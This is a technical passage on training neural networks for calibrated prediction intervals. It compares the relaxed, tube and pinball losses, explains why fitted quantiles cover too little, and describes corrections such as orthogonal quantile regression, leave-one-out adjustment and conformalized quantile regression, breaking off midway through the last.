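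The two changes together have a simple meaning. If m is the midpoint and w the width, then κ = (y − m)² − w²/4, and the total addition to the loss is

2λκ + λw²/2 = 2λ(y − m)².

The width cancels, leaving a squared error that pulls the midpoint towards the mean outcome. With skewed errors this usually narrows the interval, because the relaxed loss alone puts the midpoint far towards the long tail. For the log-normal errors, λ = 1.35 gives exactly the shortest interval. Smaller values leave the interval too high, and as λ grows, the interval approaches −0.30 to 3.60, which is centred on the mean and includes impossible negative values. The best λ depends on the shape of the errors, which the forecaster doesn't know and which can vary between inputs. The term also doesn't remove the sensitivity to outliers, because they move the mean too.

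Pouplin and colleagues tested the relaxed loss on artificial noise at 80% nominal coverage. With normal noise, every method gave an interval width of 0.26. With skewed noise from a truncated normal distribution, the width was 1.61 for the pinball loss, 1.72 for the relaxed loss and 1.50 for the relaxed loss with the width term, and coverage was 80% or 81% in each case. Without the width term, the relaxed loss therefore gave wider intervals than the pinball loss on skewed noise, as the condition on the means predicts.

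### The tube loss

Anand, Bandyopadhyay and Chandra (2024), in *Tube Loss*, avoid products of errors. They place a dividing line inside the interval at d = rU + (1 − r)L, where the user chooses r between 0 and 1, and define the loss as

(1 − α)(y − U) if y > U,

α(U − y) if d ≤ y ≤ U,

α(y − L) if L ≤ y < d,

(1 − α)(L − y) if y < L.

An outcome above the line contributes a gradient only to U, and an outcome below it only to L. The size of the gradient does not grow with the outcome's distance from the bound. For the operator's interval with r = 0.5, the line is at 31.8 GW. A peak of 35.2 GW has a loss of 0.9, and a peak of 33.2 GW has a loss of 0.1.

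Raising U by a small amount lowers the loss by 1 − α times that amount for each outcome above U and raises it by α times that amount for each outcome between the line and U. These changes cancel when the numbers of outcomes in the two groups are in the ratio α to 1 − α. The outcomes below L and those between L and the line must be in the same ratio, so a fraction α of all outcomes lies outside the interval. Anand and colleagues prove that coverage on the training data approaches 1 − α as the sample grows, but note that this does not ensure correct coverage at each input.

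The proof is sound for r = 0.5, where an outcome on the dividing line has the same loss on either side. For any other r, the loss jumps at the line. Moving a bound also moves the line, so some outcomes cross the jump. The proof wrongly assumes that this effect is negligible in large samples. For standard normal errors, a 90% target and r = 0.3, the interval from −1.62 to 1.53 has the lowest expected loss but covers only 88.4%. Because the derivative at each outcome does not include the jump, gradient descent instead converges to the interval from −2.26 to 1.35, where the ratios balance and coverage is 90%. The coverage result therefore describes the interval that training reaches better than the one that minimizes the loss.

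Lowering r moves the interval down, which suits errors with a long upper tail. Anand and colleagues present r = 0.5 as the setting for a centred interval, but it gives one only if the median lies halfway between the bounds. These are the 90% intervals for the log-normal errors under each loss:

| Target | Interval | Width | Misses below | Misses above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval score | 0.19 to 5.18 | 5.0 | 5% | 5% |
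| Relaxed loss | 0.26 to 10.37 | 10.1 | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Relaxed loss, very large λ | −0.30 to 3.60 | 3.9 | 0% | 10% |
| Tube loss, r = 0.5 | 0.28 to 30.9 | 30.6 | 9.97% | 0.03% |
| Shortest interval | 0.04 to 3.61 | 3.6 | 0.05% | 9.95% |

Training on the tube loss would settle at the central interval with r = 0.16 and at the shortest interval with r = 0.01. The user therefore still has to search for a suitable r, as with pairs of quantile levels.

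An experiment by Anand and colleagues shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. They fitted 80% intervals to data with skewed noise from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. At r = 0.5 the intervals were 6.47 wide, compared with 5.67 for the true central interval. Lowering r to 0.1 cut the width by 22%, to about 5.06, with almost the same coverage. That is 11% narrower than the true central interval.

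The tube loss can also take a width term, δ(U − L), which lowers coverage by 2δ. Anand and colleagues use it only when coverage on validation data is above the nominal level. On the Servo dataset, which has 167 observations, the term cut interval width by 44%, apparently without loss of coverage. But the test set had only about 17 cases, so one more miss would have lowered coverage by about six percentage points.

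### How the losses compare in tests

Researchers who proposed one of the losses ran each of these comparisons, and they tuned their own method with the most knowledge of it.

Pouplin and colleagues trained small networks on 12 public datasets at 90% nominal coverage, ten times each. The relaxed loss with the width term and the pinball loss both gave coverage within 2.5 percentage points of 90% on all 12 datasets. The average deviation was 0.93 points for the relaxed loss and 1.45 for the pinball loss. The relaxed loss gave the narrowest intervals, or tied for the narrowest, on nine datasets and the pinball loss on eight, so the gain over ordinary pinball training was small. The quality-driven loss, which counts how many targets in a batch fall inside their intervals, came within the same margin of 90% on 11 datasets but never gave the narrowest intervals.

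Anand and colleagues repeated this benchmark with the tube loss and ranked it best on nine datasets and the pinball loss best on three. They chose the method with the narrowest intervals among those that covered at least 90%. Relaxed intervals covered between 88% and 90% on ten of the datasets, so this rule excluded them there however narrow they were. One of the tube loss's nine wins was on the yacht data, where it covered 89.3% and should also have been excluded.

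Nine datasets appear in both papers with results for the relaxed loss. Each cell gives coverage and then mean width:

| Dataset | Tube loss | Relaxed loss, in the tube loss paper | Relaxed loss, in its own paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 91.6%, 0.44 | 88.1%, 0.40 | 89.8%, 0.51 |
| Concrete | 91.1%, 0.46 | 88.7%, 0.47 | 90.0%, 0.43 |
| Energy | 90.1%, 0.23 | 89.7%, 0.23 | 89.9%, 0.13 |
| Kin8nm | 89.0%, 0.42 | 89.3%, 0.42 | 90.6%, 0.34 |
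| Naval | 91.0%, 0.02 | 88.8%, 0.03 | 91.0%, 0.01 |
| Power plant | 90.3%, 0.04 | 89.3%, 0.07 | 90.7%, 0.03 |
| Protein | 92.2%, 1.68 | 88.5%, 1.50 | 90.1%, 1.59 |
| Wine | 91.2%, 0.26 | 90.2%, 0.33 | 89.4%, 0.35 |
| Yacht | 89.3%, 0.16 | 90.3%, 0.33 | 93.2%, 0.27 |

If we use the figures from the relaxed loss's own paper, it gives narrower intervals than the tube loss on six of the nine, so the ranking depends on who trained the networks.

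Anand and colleagues got even worse results with the quality-driven loss. On the power plant data, they report a width of 1.14 and coverage of 62%. Pearce and colleagues had used ensembles to obtain 95% intervals about 0.03 wide in the same units, so the later networks had probably failed to train. In a separate test with uniform noise between −1 and 1, Anand and colleagues report 95% coverage and a width of 1.78 for the tube loss, against 98% and 2.17 for the quality-driven loss. But intervals with an average width of 1.78 can contain at most 89% of such noise on average, so the tube loss figures cannot hold for new data in general.

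The evidence on outliers is more convincing, because theory predicts the result. Anand and colleagues took 3,000 artificial points and added 60 whose outcomes were ten times too large. The relaxed bounds moved far from the true 80% interval, and the interval between them shrank to zero width near one input. The tube bounds, with r = 0.3, stayed close to the truth.

On all six time series tested with a 95% coverage target, recurrent networks trained on the tube loss gave narrower intervals than networks trained on the pinball loss, though on one series they covered only 94%. They also took 33% to 63% less time to train, mostly because the comparison trained a separate pinball network for each bound, when one network with two outputs would do. On 26,304 hourly wind speeds from San Francisco, the best tube network had an interval width of 4.56, compared with 4.96 for the best pinball network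 that reached 95% coverage. A network that outputs a mixture of normal distributions had a width of 4.62 but ranked tenth of twelve because its coverage was 94.9%, just below the target.

When Anand and colleagues gave both kinds of network the same conformal correction, which brings coverage close to the nominal level, the advantage disappeared. Tube intervals were narrower on four of nine datasets, wider on four and equally wide on one.

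### Which intervals a score can target

A type of interval is elicitable if some score has its lowest expected value at that interval and nowhere else, for every distribution in the class under study. Central intervals are elicitable when their quantiles are unique, because the interval score meets this condition. Determining whether other types are elicitable relies on the fact that a score's expected value under a mixture of two distributions is the weighted average of its expected values under each.

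No score can rate all intervals with 90% coverage as equally good and all others as worse. To see why, let interval A cover 90% of outcomes under each of two distributions, and let interval B cover 95% under one and 85% under the other. Such a score would rate B worse than A in expectation under each distribution, and therefore also under an equal mixture of the two. But both intervals cover 90% of outcomes under the mixture, so their expected scores there should be equal, which is a contradiction. A loss that guarantees coverage must therefore also rank some intervals with that coverage above others. The interval score ranks those with equal tails highest, the relaxed loss ranks those with equal means highest, and the tube loss's ranking depends on r.

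The shortest interval fails for a related reason, which Brehmer and Gneiting illustrate with an example from earlier work. Suppose that 90% of outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under distribution F, and between 0 and 2 under distribution G. In both cases the other 10% are spread evenly between 2 and 5. The shortest 90% interval is 0 to 1 under F and 0 to 2 under G, so a score that targets the shortest interval must rate 0 to 1 better than 0 to 2 under F by some margin. Mixing a tiny amount of G into F barely changes the expected scores, so 0 to 1 still scores better. But 0 to 1 no longer covers 90% of outcomes, and the shortest interval that does is now 0 to 2.

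Brehmer and Gneiting extend the result to broad classes of distributions, including all single-peaked distributions of counts with a given positive peak. Their theorem for continuous outcomes relies on distributions with gaps, where the density is zero. It is still unknown whether a score exists for classes with positive density everywhere, such as mixtures of normal distributions. If the errors are known to be symmetric with a single peak, the shortest interval is the central one, which minimizes the expected interval score.

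This means that no fixed penalty on width can lead to the shortest interval under every error distribution. The λ that works for log-normal errors fails for others. The theorem does not apply to losses that count hits over a batch, because they are not averages of separate scores for each case. However, these losses target the narrowest average width at a given average coverage rather than the shortest interval at each input.

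Brehmer and Gneiting recommend central intervals and the interval score. Central intervals are elicitable, and they stay central when the user changes the scale. For the logarithm of the log-normal error, the shortest 90% interval is −1.64 to 1.64, which is also the central interval. On the original scale it becomes 0.19 to 5.18, which is still central but no longer the shortest.

A forecaster who still wants narrow intervals can estimate all quantiles and then pick the closest pair whose levels are 0.9 apart. Pouplin and colleagues tried this with Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz's network that takes the level as an input. The closest pair came within 2.5 points of 90% coverage on five of the 12 datasets, compared with nine for the central pair. The search tends to select pairs that are close together only because of estimation errors. With another network, whose quantiles cannot cross, the closest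 pair covered 57% of outcomes on the concrete data, compared with 73% for the central pair.

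## Why trained quantiles cover too little, and training terms that correct it

The central intervals that covered 73% of the concrete data were meant to cover 90%. Such misses are common, and the intervals nearly always cover too little rather than too much. The true quantile minimizes the pinball loss averaged over all the outcomes that could occur, but training minimizes the loss on a finite sample, so the fitted quantile partly follows the noise in that sample. An upper bound that lies above 95% of the training outcomes then lies above fewer than 95% of new ones.

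### How much coverage a linear fit loses

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, calculated the shortfall for a case in which nothing else is wrong. The outcome is a weighted sum of d inputs plus noise. The inputs are independent and normal, and the noise is independent of them. Its density must be smooth and positive at the τ-quantile but can otherwise have any shape. The true quantile is then a linear function of the inputs, and a linear model with an intercept learns it from n examples by minimising the pinball loss without regularisation. If n and d grow together and d/n stays at a small constant, the coverage of a quantile at level τ above one half converges to a value below τ:

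coverage ≈ τ − (τ − ½) d/n.

With τ = 0.95 and ten examples per input, this gives 0.95 − 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.905, so new outcomes exceed the bound 9.5% of the time instead of 5%. Getting within one percentage point of 95% takes about 45 examples per input.

Lower quantiles are off by the same amount in the opposite direction, so 9.5% of outcomes fall below the fitted 0.05-quantile. The nominal 90% interval between the two bounds therefore covers about 81% of outcomes. In general, coverage falls from 1 − α to roughly (1 − α)(1 − d/n), provided the bounds do not cross.

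The bias is toward undercoverage mainly because of errors in the weights. These make the fitted bound too high at some inputs and too low at others, and their effects on coverage do not cancel. Suppose the noise is standard normal and the correct bound is 1.645, the 0.95-quantile. If the fitted bound is 0.5 too high at half of the inputs and 0.5 too low at the rest, it covers 98.4% of outcomes in the first half and 87.4% in the second. The average is 92.9%, below the 95% target, because the noise density is higher just below the quantile than just above it.

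The intercept has an error too. Let f be the density of the noise at its τ-quantile and f′ the slope of the density there. Combining the formula for the intercept error that Bai and colleagues derive with the usual large-sample variance of the weights splits the change in coverage into two parts:

- from the weights: (d/n) · τ(1 − τ) f′ / (2f²)
- from the intercept: −(d/n) · [τ(1 − τ) f′ / (2f²) + τ − ½].

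The terms that depend on the noise cancel, so the total loss of coverage does not depend on the noise distribution. For normal noise, with τ = 0.95 and d/n = 0.1, the weights lower coverage by 3.8 percentage points and the intercept lowers it by 0.7. If the noise has an exponential upper tail, the weights lower coverage by 4.75 points and the intercept raises it by 0.25.

Bai and colleagues also prove a more general result for τ above ¾ and a known intercept. If the inputs are symmetrically distributed and the noise is symmetric with a single peak, any estimate with a small error in its weights covers too little, by at least a constant times the squared error. The noise may now be larger at some inputs than at others, and the result holds for any method of fitting the weights, including those that don't use the pinball loss.

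Older theory did not reveal the bias. If d stays fixed while n grows, coverage converges to τ. Steinwart and Christmann's inequality bounds the distance between a fitted quantile and the true one, but it doesn't determine whether coverage will be too high or too low.

In simulations with 100 inputs, coverage closely matched the full theoretical value. The straight-line formula was accurate for nearly all values of d/n at τ = 0.8, but only for small values at τ = 0.9 and 0.95. In a similar simulation with 300 examples and 90 inputs, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, found that more than 20% of new outcomes exceeded the fitted 0.9-quantile, instead of the intended 10%. The straight-line formula gives 22% for this case.

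Other losses have the same problem. Gibbs and Candès (2025) show in *Characterizing the Training-Conditional Coverage of Full Conformal Inference in High Dimensions* that when d/n stays constant, intervals based on the training residuals of a regularised linear regression cover too little, no matter how large the sample is.

### From linear models to networks

Replacing d with the number of weights does not make the formula valid for a deep network, and can even give a negative coverage when the network has more weights than examples. Bai and colleagues treat the linear version of this case separately. If d is sufficiently larger than n and the noise is symmetric, gradient descent ends at a function that passes through every training outcome. About half of new outcomes fall below that function, whatever τ was. The function is also the same for every τ, so the interval between the lower and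 upper bounds has zero width.

Networks in practice stop training long before that point. Bai and colleagues trained several models to predict the 0.9-quantile on six real datasets. Two were networks with two hidden layers of 64 or 512 units. A third had 512 units per layer but kept its hidden layers at their random starting values and trained only the last layer. The table gives the share of test outcomes below the predicted quantile, which should be 90%:

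| Dataset | Training examples | Linear | 64 units | 512 units | 512 units, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community crime | 1,599 | 88.6% | 76.5% | 63.1% | 87.9% |
| Bike sharing | 8,708 | 89.6% | 88.8% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Student achievement | 1,728 | 89.5% | 83.1% | 69.7% | 88.1% |
| Medical spending, panel 19 | 12,628 | 90.1% | 85.5% | 78.6% | 89.0% |
| Medical spending, panel 20 | 14,032 | 90.1% | 86.5% | 80.8% | 89.6% |
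| Medical spending, panel 21 | 12,524 | 90.0% | 83.8% | 73.1% | 89.2% |

The direction of the bias and its dependence on the model's flexibility carry over to neural networks, but its size does not. On the crime data, the last-layer network has 512 trained weights for 1,599 examples. The formula predicts coverage of 77%, but the network covered 88%, probably because gradient descent stopped well short of the exact minimum that the theorem assumes. The fully trained network with 512 units has about 315,000 weights for the same examples, so the formula gives no useful prediction for it.

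A misspecified model could also cause under-coverage. To check this for linear models, Bai and colleagues replaced the real outcomes in one medical dataset with outcomes simulated from a linear model. Coverage fell short by similar amounts with real and simulated outcomes when d/n was 0.1 or higher.

### A lower loss with worse calibration

Chung and colleagues attribute the problem to the pinball loss. They prove that for any model that is perfectly calibrated on average on a finite dataset, another model has a lower pinball loss on the same data at every quantile level but worse calibration.

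The proof relies on changing one prediction. In an example with τ = 0.9, 90 of 100 outcomes lie below their predicted quantiles. One of the other ten lies 1 GW above its prediction, which gives a loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Raising that prediction to 4.5 GW above the outcome, while leaving the other 99 unchanged, reduces the loss to 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45 and increases the number of outcomes below their predictions to 91.

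The proposition shows that fitting individual outcomes lowers the training loss. Moving the prediction exactly onto the outcome would have cut its loss to zero, and a network flexible enough to do this everywhere becomes the function with zero-width intervals described above. The proposition doesn't explain why trained quantiles cover too little, because the rival model in its proof covers too much.

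This is consistent with the pinball loss being a proper scoring rule, because that property concerns the expected loss over the distribution that generates the outcomes. When every input occurs only once in the dataset, the empirical distribution at each input is a single observed value, and all its quantiles equal that value. A network that interpolates the data therefore minimizes the training loss but does not give the population quantiles.

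The second finding of Chung and colleagues is harder to attribute to the training sample because it concerns test data. They built a dataset with known noise by fitting a network to Boston house prices, replacing each price with the network's prediction, and adding uniform noise with a range equal to 5% of the range of the predictions. They then trained a network that takes the quantile level as an input. Its pinball loss on test data kept falling while its calibration on the same data got worse and its intervals narrowed. At the epoch with the lowest validation loss, the intervals were too narrow for the true noise. With uniform noise, intervals that are too narrow on average must also cover too little.

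This is possible because the pinball loss combines two things, how well the forecast locates the outcome and how well its spread matches the errors. A gain in the first can outweigh a loss in the second. The earlier simulation, with one forecaster who saw the state and one who ignored it, gives an example. The table adds a third, who knows the state but halves the spread:

| Forecaster | Coverage of the 90% interval | Expected CRPS |
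|---|---|---|
| Ignores the state, correct long-run spread | 90% | 0.80 |
| Knows the state, half the correct spread | 59% | 0.61 |
| Knows the state, correct spread | 90% | 0.56 |

A network that moves from the first row towards the second during training improves its test loss but makes its calibration much worse. The true quantiles still have the lowest expected loss, but early stopping on validation loss does not guarantee that training reaches them.

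Ordinary regularisation did not solve the problem. Chung and colleagues tried two weight penalties and dropout, which switches off random units during training, at 40 strengths each. For each of eight datasets they reported the best-calibrated of the three methods, yet calibration improved on only three datasets and worsened on five. They argue that because the level τ is an input to this network, a penalty that makes the output smoother also makes it vary less with τ, which pushes the quantiles together.

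### Scoring calibration and width separately

Chung and colleagues therefore proposed a loss with one term for calibration and one for width. Let p be the share of outcomes in a batch that are at or below their predicted τ-quantiles. The calibration term is

C = average of max(0, y − q) if p < τ,

C = average of max(0, q − y) if p > τ,

and zero if p = τ. If too few outcomes lie below the predictions, the outcomes above pull the predictions up. If too many do, the outcomes below pull them down. The second term, P, is the average distance between the predicted quantiles at τ and 1 − τ. It applies only when that pair covers more outcomes than it should, so the network gets no reward for narrowing intervals that already miss too often. The whole loss is

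(1 − λ) C + λ P,

averaged over random levels τ.

The formula has a weakness in small batches. For τ = 0.95, it pulls a prediction that is slightly too low up with a strength of about 0.05, and one that is slightly too high down with a strength of about 0.95. A batch of 64 can't have exactly 95% of its outcomes below the predictions, so one of the two pulls always acts. For a single output shared by all inputs, they balance at a coverage of about 90% instead of 95%.

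A second change, group batching, puts examples with similar values of one input in the same batch. Random batches resemble the whole dataset, so a loss that counts outcomes per batch can enforce calibration only on average. Chung and colleagues sort the examples by one input and cut the sorted list into batches. They move to the next input each time they do this, with rounds of random batches in between. For the electricity operator, sorting by temperature would put the coldest days in one batch, so the loss would penalize bounds that are too low on those days.

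Calibration error here is the average gap between the quantile level τ and the share of test outcomes below the predicted quantile, over levels from 0.01 to 0.99. The table compares ordinary pinball training with the new loss and group batching on seven datasets. It leaves out an eighth, Naval, because the paper gives two conflicting results for it. Widths are for 95% intervals and are comparable only within a row.

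| Dataset | Calibration error (points), pinball | Calibration error (points), new loss | Width, pinball | Width, new loss | Test pinball loss, pinball | Test pinball loss, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.0 | 8.5 | 9.3 | 10.9 | 0.088 | 0.103 |
| Concrete | 9.3 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 17.3 | 0.085 | 0.118 |
| Energy | 9.8 | 5.8 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 0.014 | 0.017 |
| Kin8nm | 4.4 | 3.5 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 0.078 | 0.096 |
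| Power plant | 2.6 | 2.0 | 13.4 | 13.1 | 0.057 | 0.064 |
| Wine | 4.2 | 4.2 | 29.5 | 26.0 | 0.205 | 0.210 |
| Yacht | 9.4 | 8.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.012 | 0.019 |

A larger test used measurements from a nuclear fusion reactor, with 468 inputs, 100,000 training examples and ten quantities to predict. Pinball training left calibration errors of 3 to 6 points even with that much data. The new loss reduced the error for eight quantities, increased it slightly for one and left one unchanged. Its intervals were 18% to 63% wider.

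Intervals that cover too little have to widen, so extra width is not in itself a fault. If the errors are normal and the interval is centred correctly, going from 81% to 90% coverage takes 26% more width and improves the expected interval score by 6%. A correction that only restored the missing width should therefore lower the pinball loss on test data. The new loss improved calibration on average but made the forecasts worse overall, raising the pinball loss on all seven datasets in the table, on Naval, and for all ten fusion quantities, where the increase was between 2% and 14%.

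This is probably because the calibration term is zero once the right share of outcomes in a batch lies below the predictions, however badly the individual predictions fit their inputs. The pinball loss still penalizes a bad fit.

Even without the new loss, group batching with ordinary pinball training reduced the calibration error on seven of eight datasets, for example from 9.8 to 7.1 points on Concrete and from 10.2 to 6.9 on Energy. It also widened the intervals on six. This is a little surprising, because the pinball loss scores each outcome separately, so regrouping the examples leaves the total loss and its minimum unchanged. The benefit must come from how training proceeds, and nobody has shown how well it would carry over to other optimisers or batch sizes.

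Chung and colleagues also trained a network on the interval score, averaged over all nominal coverages. For one interval, this score is the pinball loss multiplied by 2/α, where α is one minus the nominal coverage. The factor is 20 for a 90% interval and 4 for a 50% interval, so the averaged score gives more weight to the tails than the pinball loss does. Training on it with group batching gave lower calibration errors than ordinary pinball training on seven of the eight datasets.

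The best results came from a method that trains on quantiles estimated from groups of nearby examples instead of on individual outcomes. It first fits a network to the mean. For each training example, it then computes quantiles of the residuals of nearby examples, and it trains a second network to predict those quantiles by ordinary regression. The neighbourhoods held between 10 and 50 examples on average. This method had the lowest calibration error on seven of eight datasets. It also had the lowest test pinball loss on seven of eight, below that of the network trained to minimise pinball loss directly. On Concrete the loss was 0.059 instead of 0.085. Good calibration is therefore compatible with a low pinball loss, and the poor calibration comes from how flexible networks fit single outcomes. The method depends on near neighbours, though, and Chung and colleagues did not try it on the fusion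 data, which has 468 inputs.

### Making misses independent of width

All these terms use shares of outcomes, either overall or in a batch. *Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression* (Feldman, Bates and Romano, 2021) starts from the fact that if each interval covers its outcome with probability 0.9 whatever the input, then an interval's width is statistically independent of whether it misses.

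The earlier forecaster who gamed average coverage violates this condition, because the wide intervals for hard days missed more often than the narrow ones for easy days, giving a correlation of −0.12 between width and coverage.

Orthogonal quantile regression adds a penalty for such dependence:

pinball loss + γ · R(widths, hits),

where γ is a constant that the user chooses. R is either the absolute correlation between width and hit or a more general measure, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which is zero only if the two are fully independent. As in the quality-driven loss, a smooth function replaces the yes-or-no hit. Feldman and colleagues prove that the true quantiles still minimise the expected loss. The argument is short: the true quantiles minimise the pinball loss, and they also bring the penalty to zero, its lowest possible value.

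Their main illustration has a majority group with 80% of the examples and a minority group with much noisier outcomes. Group membership is one of the inputs. Both networks aimed for 90% coverage, and the results are from the epoch with the lowest validation loss:

| Group | Coverage, pinball | Coverage, with penalty | Width, pinball | Width, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80% | 86% | 1.55 | 1.62 |
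| Minority | 68% | 83% | 6.45 | 9.33 |

The gap between the groups shrank from 12 points to 3. In the majority group, coverage rose by 6 points with intervals only 5% wider. If the errors were normal, widening alone would have required about 15% more width, so the bounds must also have been better placed. In the minority group, the intervals grew by 45%, and widening alone would have required 38%, so the added coverage came almost entirely from width. Feldman and colleagues note that the penalty also delayed overfitting, so the network could train for longer. They also report improvements on nine real datasets, with both the pinball loss and the interval score.

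Independence between interval width and misses is necessary for correct coverage at every input, but not sufficient. If every interval has the same width, the two are independent even if all the misses occur on cold days. The penalty also does not include the nominal coverage level, so intervals that cover 80% of outcomes at every input satisfy it. This may be why both groups in the example stayed below 90%.

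### Recalibration as part of training

Forecasters often correct a trained model's quantiles on held-out data. *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression* (Dheur and Ben Taieb, 2024) moves some of that correction into training. For each example in a batch, the method computes the level F(y), which is the forecast probability of a value no greater than the outcome y. These levels are uniform between 0 and 1 if the forecasts are calibrated on average, and too many are close to 0 or 1 if the forecasts are too narrow. The method estimates the distribution function G of the levels, replaces each forecast F with the corrected forecast G(F), and trains the network on the likelihood of the outcomes under the corrected forecasts. Because G helps correct the overall spread, the network can mainly learn differences between inputs. On 57 tabular datasets, this improved predictive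 accuracy while calibration stayed good.

Dheur and Ben Taieb had earlier compared many penalties and corrections in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (2023). Penalties during training balanced calibration and sharpness well, but corrections after training gave better calibration. The researchers attribute this better calibration to the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction, which no training penalty has.

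### Calibration on simulated series

A penalty on real data can never compare coverage input by input, because each input occurs once. With simulated data it can. Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026), in *The Simulacrum*, train forecasting networks entirely on artificial time series. For each batch they draw J processes, for example autoregressions with different coefficients, and simulate R separate series from each. The share of the R outcomes below the predicted quantile estimates the coverage for that one process, and the loss is

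pinball loss + λ · (1/J) Σ_j (coverage for process j − τ)².

A smooth function again replaces the count. The pinball loss keeps the quantile at the right level for each series, and the penalty corrects coverage separately for each process.

R, the number of series per process, has to be large. With a small R, the measured coverage varies by chance, and it varies less when the true coverage is close to 100%. The penalty therefore favours upper quantiles that are too high. For τ = 0.95 and an exact count, the penalty is lowest at a true coverage of 95.5% if R is 100, and at 100% if R is 10.

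Montero-Manso and Scharth tested the method on autoregressions of order five with normal errors and between 12 and 64 observations. They report that its intervals came much closer to correct coverage for each process than those from classical formulas or ordinary training. Results for a similar penalty on bias give a rough idea of the trade-off. For the third coefficient of these autoregressions, that penalty cut the squared bias from 0.0092 to 0.0001 but raised the mean squared error by 10%.

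The calibration applies to the kinds of process that were simulated. The loss doesn't assume an error distribution, but simulating data requires choosing one, and here it was the normal. A forecaster who wants to avoid that assumption would have to simulate many error distributions and hope that the real one resembles some of them.

### The leave-one-out correction

For linear models, a forecaster can measure the missing coverage directly without setting data aside. The forecaster removes one training example, refits the model, checks whether the removed outcome falls below the new quantile, and repeats this for all n examples. The share of removed outcomes that fall below is an almost unbiased estimate of coverage on new data. Refitting for every example takes n fits, but Gibbs and colleagues show that a single fit is enough.

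Their shortcut uses the dual variables of the pinball problem, one number ηᵢ per training example, which standard solvers can return along with the weights. The value of ηᵢ is τ if the outcome lies above the fitted surface and −(1 − τ) if it lies below. A linear fit with d inputs and an intercept passes exactly through about d + 1 outcomes, and for these ηᵢ lies between the two values. Gibbs and colleagues prove that ηᵢ is positive if the outcome would lie above a surface fitted without that example, and negative if it would lie below. Apart from ties, the leave-one-out coverage is therefore the share of examples with ηᵢ ≤ 0.

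This also gives a simple way to see where the formula of Bai and colleagues comes from. Take 1,000 examples, 100 inputs and τ = 0.9. About 100 outcomes lie exactly on the surface. When d/n is small, their dual values are spread roughly evenly between −0.1 and 0.9, with an average of 0.4. All dual values must add up to zero, which is possible only if about 850 outcomes lie below the surface and 50 above it:

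50 × 0.9 − 850 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.4 = 0.

Of the 100 outcomes on the surface, about 10 have negative values and would have fallen below it anyway. The other 90 or so are on or below the surface only because fitting the model moved it to them. Coverage on new data is therefore about 860 in 1,000, or 86%, which matches the formula.

An obvious correction is to train at a higher level. Solving the formula for the level that gives coverage τ yields

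adjusted level = (τ − ½ d/n) / (1 − d/n),

or 0.944 for τ = 0.9 and d/n = 0.1. (Gibbs and colleagues print the denominator as 1 − ½ d/n, which would lower the level and looks like a misprint.) The adjusted level reaches 1 when d/n = 2(1 − τ). For τ = 0.95 that is already the case at ten examples per input, so there the approximation is at its limit and no higher level is left to try.

Gibbs and colleagues choose the level by leave-one-out coverage instead of the formula, but their adjustment has the same limit. At τ = 0.9, it restored coverage only up to d/n of about 0.1. Above that, even levels close to 1 covered too little, so they add a penalty on the squared weights and tune its strength together with the level. Among the combinations with the right leave-one-out coverage, they pick the one whose misses are least related to any single input. A second method shifts the whole quantile by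 a constant, chosen the same way. A third refits the model with each new case included and needs much more computing time per forecast.

They tested 90% intervals on crime rates, with up to 99 inputs and 400 training examples, and on how often readers shared news articles, with up to 55 inputs and 200 examples. The coverage of uncorrected quantile regression fell as they added inputs, while all three corrections kept coverage close to 90%. The two corrections that regularise the weights gave the shortest intervals of all the methods with correct coverage. An earlier randomised method gave intervals with a median length up to twice that of the level adjustment.

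Some of the width that a correction adds is therefore avoidable. Regularisation reduces the errors in the weights, which cause most of the under-coverage, so the intervals need less widening. However, it also biases where the misses occur. They were more closely related to the inputs than under the third method, though still much less than under uncorrected quantile regression.

The shortcut relies on the training problem being convex, so that every local minimum is a global one, and a deep network's is not. One could apply the shortcut to only the last layer of a network with the pinball loss, treating the hidden layers' outputs as inputs. But if the hidden layers learned from the same examples, leaving an example out when fitting the last layer would not remove its influence on the hidden layers, and the estimated coverage would still be too high.

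## Correcting intervals after training

Held-out data avoid the problem that makes the leave-one-out shortcut fail in a deep network. If a forecaster sets aside some examples before training, called the calibration set, the network's errors on them resemble its errors on new cases, so the forecaster can use those errors to correct the intervals. However, this leaves the network with fewer examples to learn from.

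### Relabelling the levels

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, keep the network's quantiles but change their levels. If only 80 of 100 calibration outcomes fall below the predicted 0.95-quantile, they relabel that quantile as the 0.80-quantile.

To correct all quantile levels at once, the method computes the level F(y) at which each calibration outcome falls in its forecast distribution. Let R(p) be the share of calibration examples for which F(y) ≤ p. If the forecasts are calibrated on average, R(p) is close to p. Kuleshov and colleagues smooth R with isotonic regression, which fits a function that never decreases, so the corrected quantiles stay in order. To forecast the quantile at level τ, the method finds the p with R(p) = τ and uses the network's quantile at level p.

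If R(0.95) = 0.80 and R(0.995) = 0.95, the corrected 0.95-quantile is the network's 0.995-quantile. A network whose highest output quantile is the 0.95-quantile does not produce that value, so relabelling cannot correct its upper tail.

Kuleshov and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets with 194 to 8,192 examples each. They measured calibration error as the sum of squared gaps between stated and observed frequencies. Relabelling reduced the error of an approximately Bayesian neural network on all eight datasets, for example from 0.205 to 0.017 on a dataset about cars. For Bayesian linear regression, it reduced the error on six datasets and raised it slightly on two.

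The method gives average calibration if there are enough calibration examples and they are drawn independently from the same population as future cases. It has no guarantee for a calibration set of a given size. Dheur and Ben Taieb's training method, described earlier, uses the same map inside the training loop.

### Conformalized quantile regression

Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, move the bounds instead of relabelling them, and their method does have a finite-sample guarantee. It works as follows:

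1. Split the data at random into a training set and a calibration set of n examples.
2. Train a network on the training set with the pinball loss, so that it outputs a lower bound L(x) and an upper bound U(x).
3. For each calibration example, compute the score E = max(L − y, y − U).
4. Let Q be the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.
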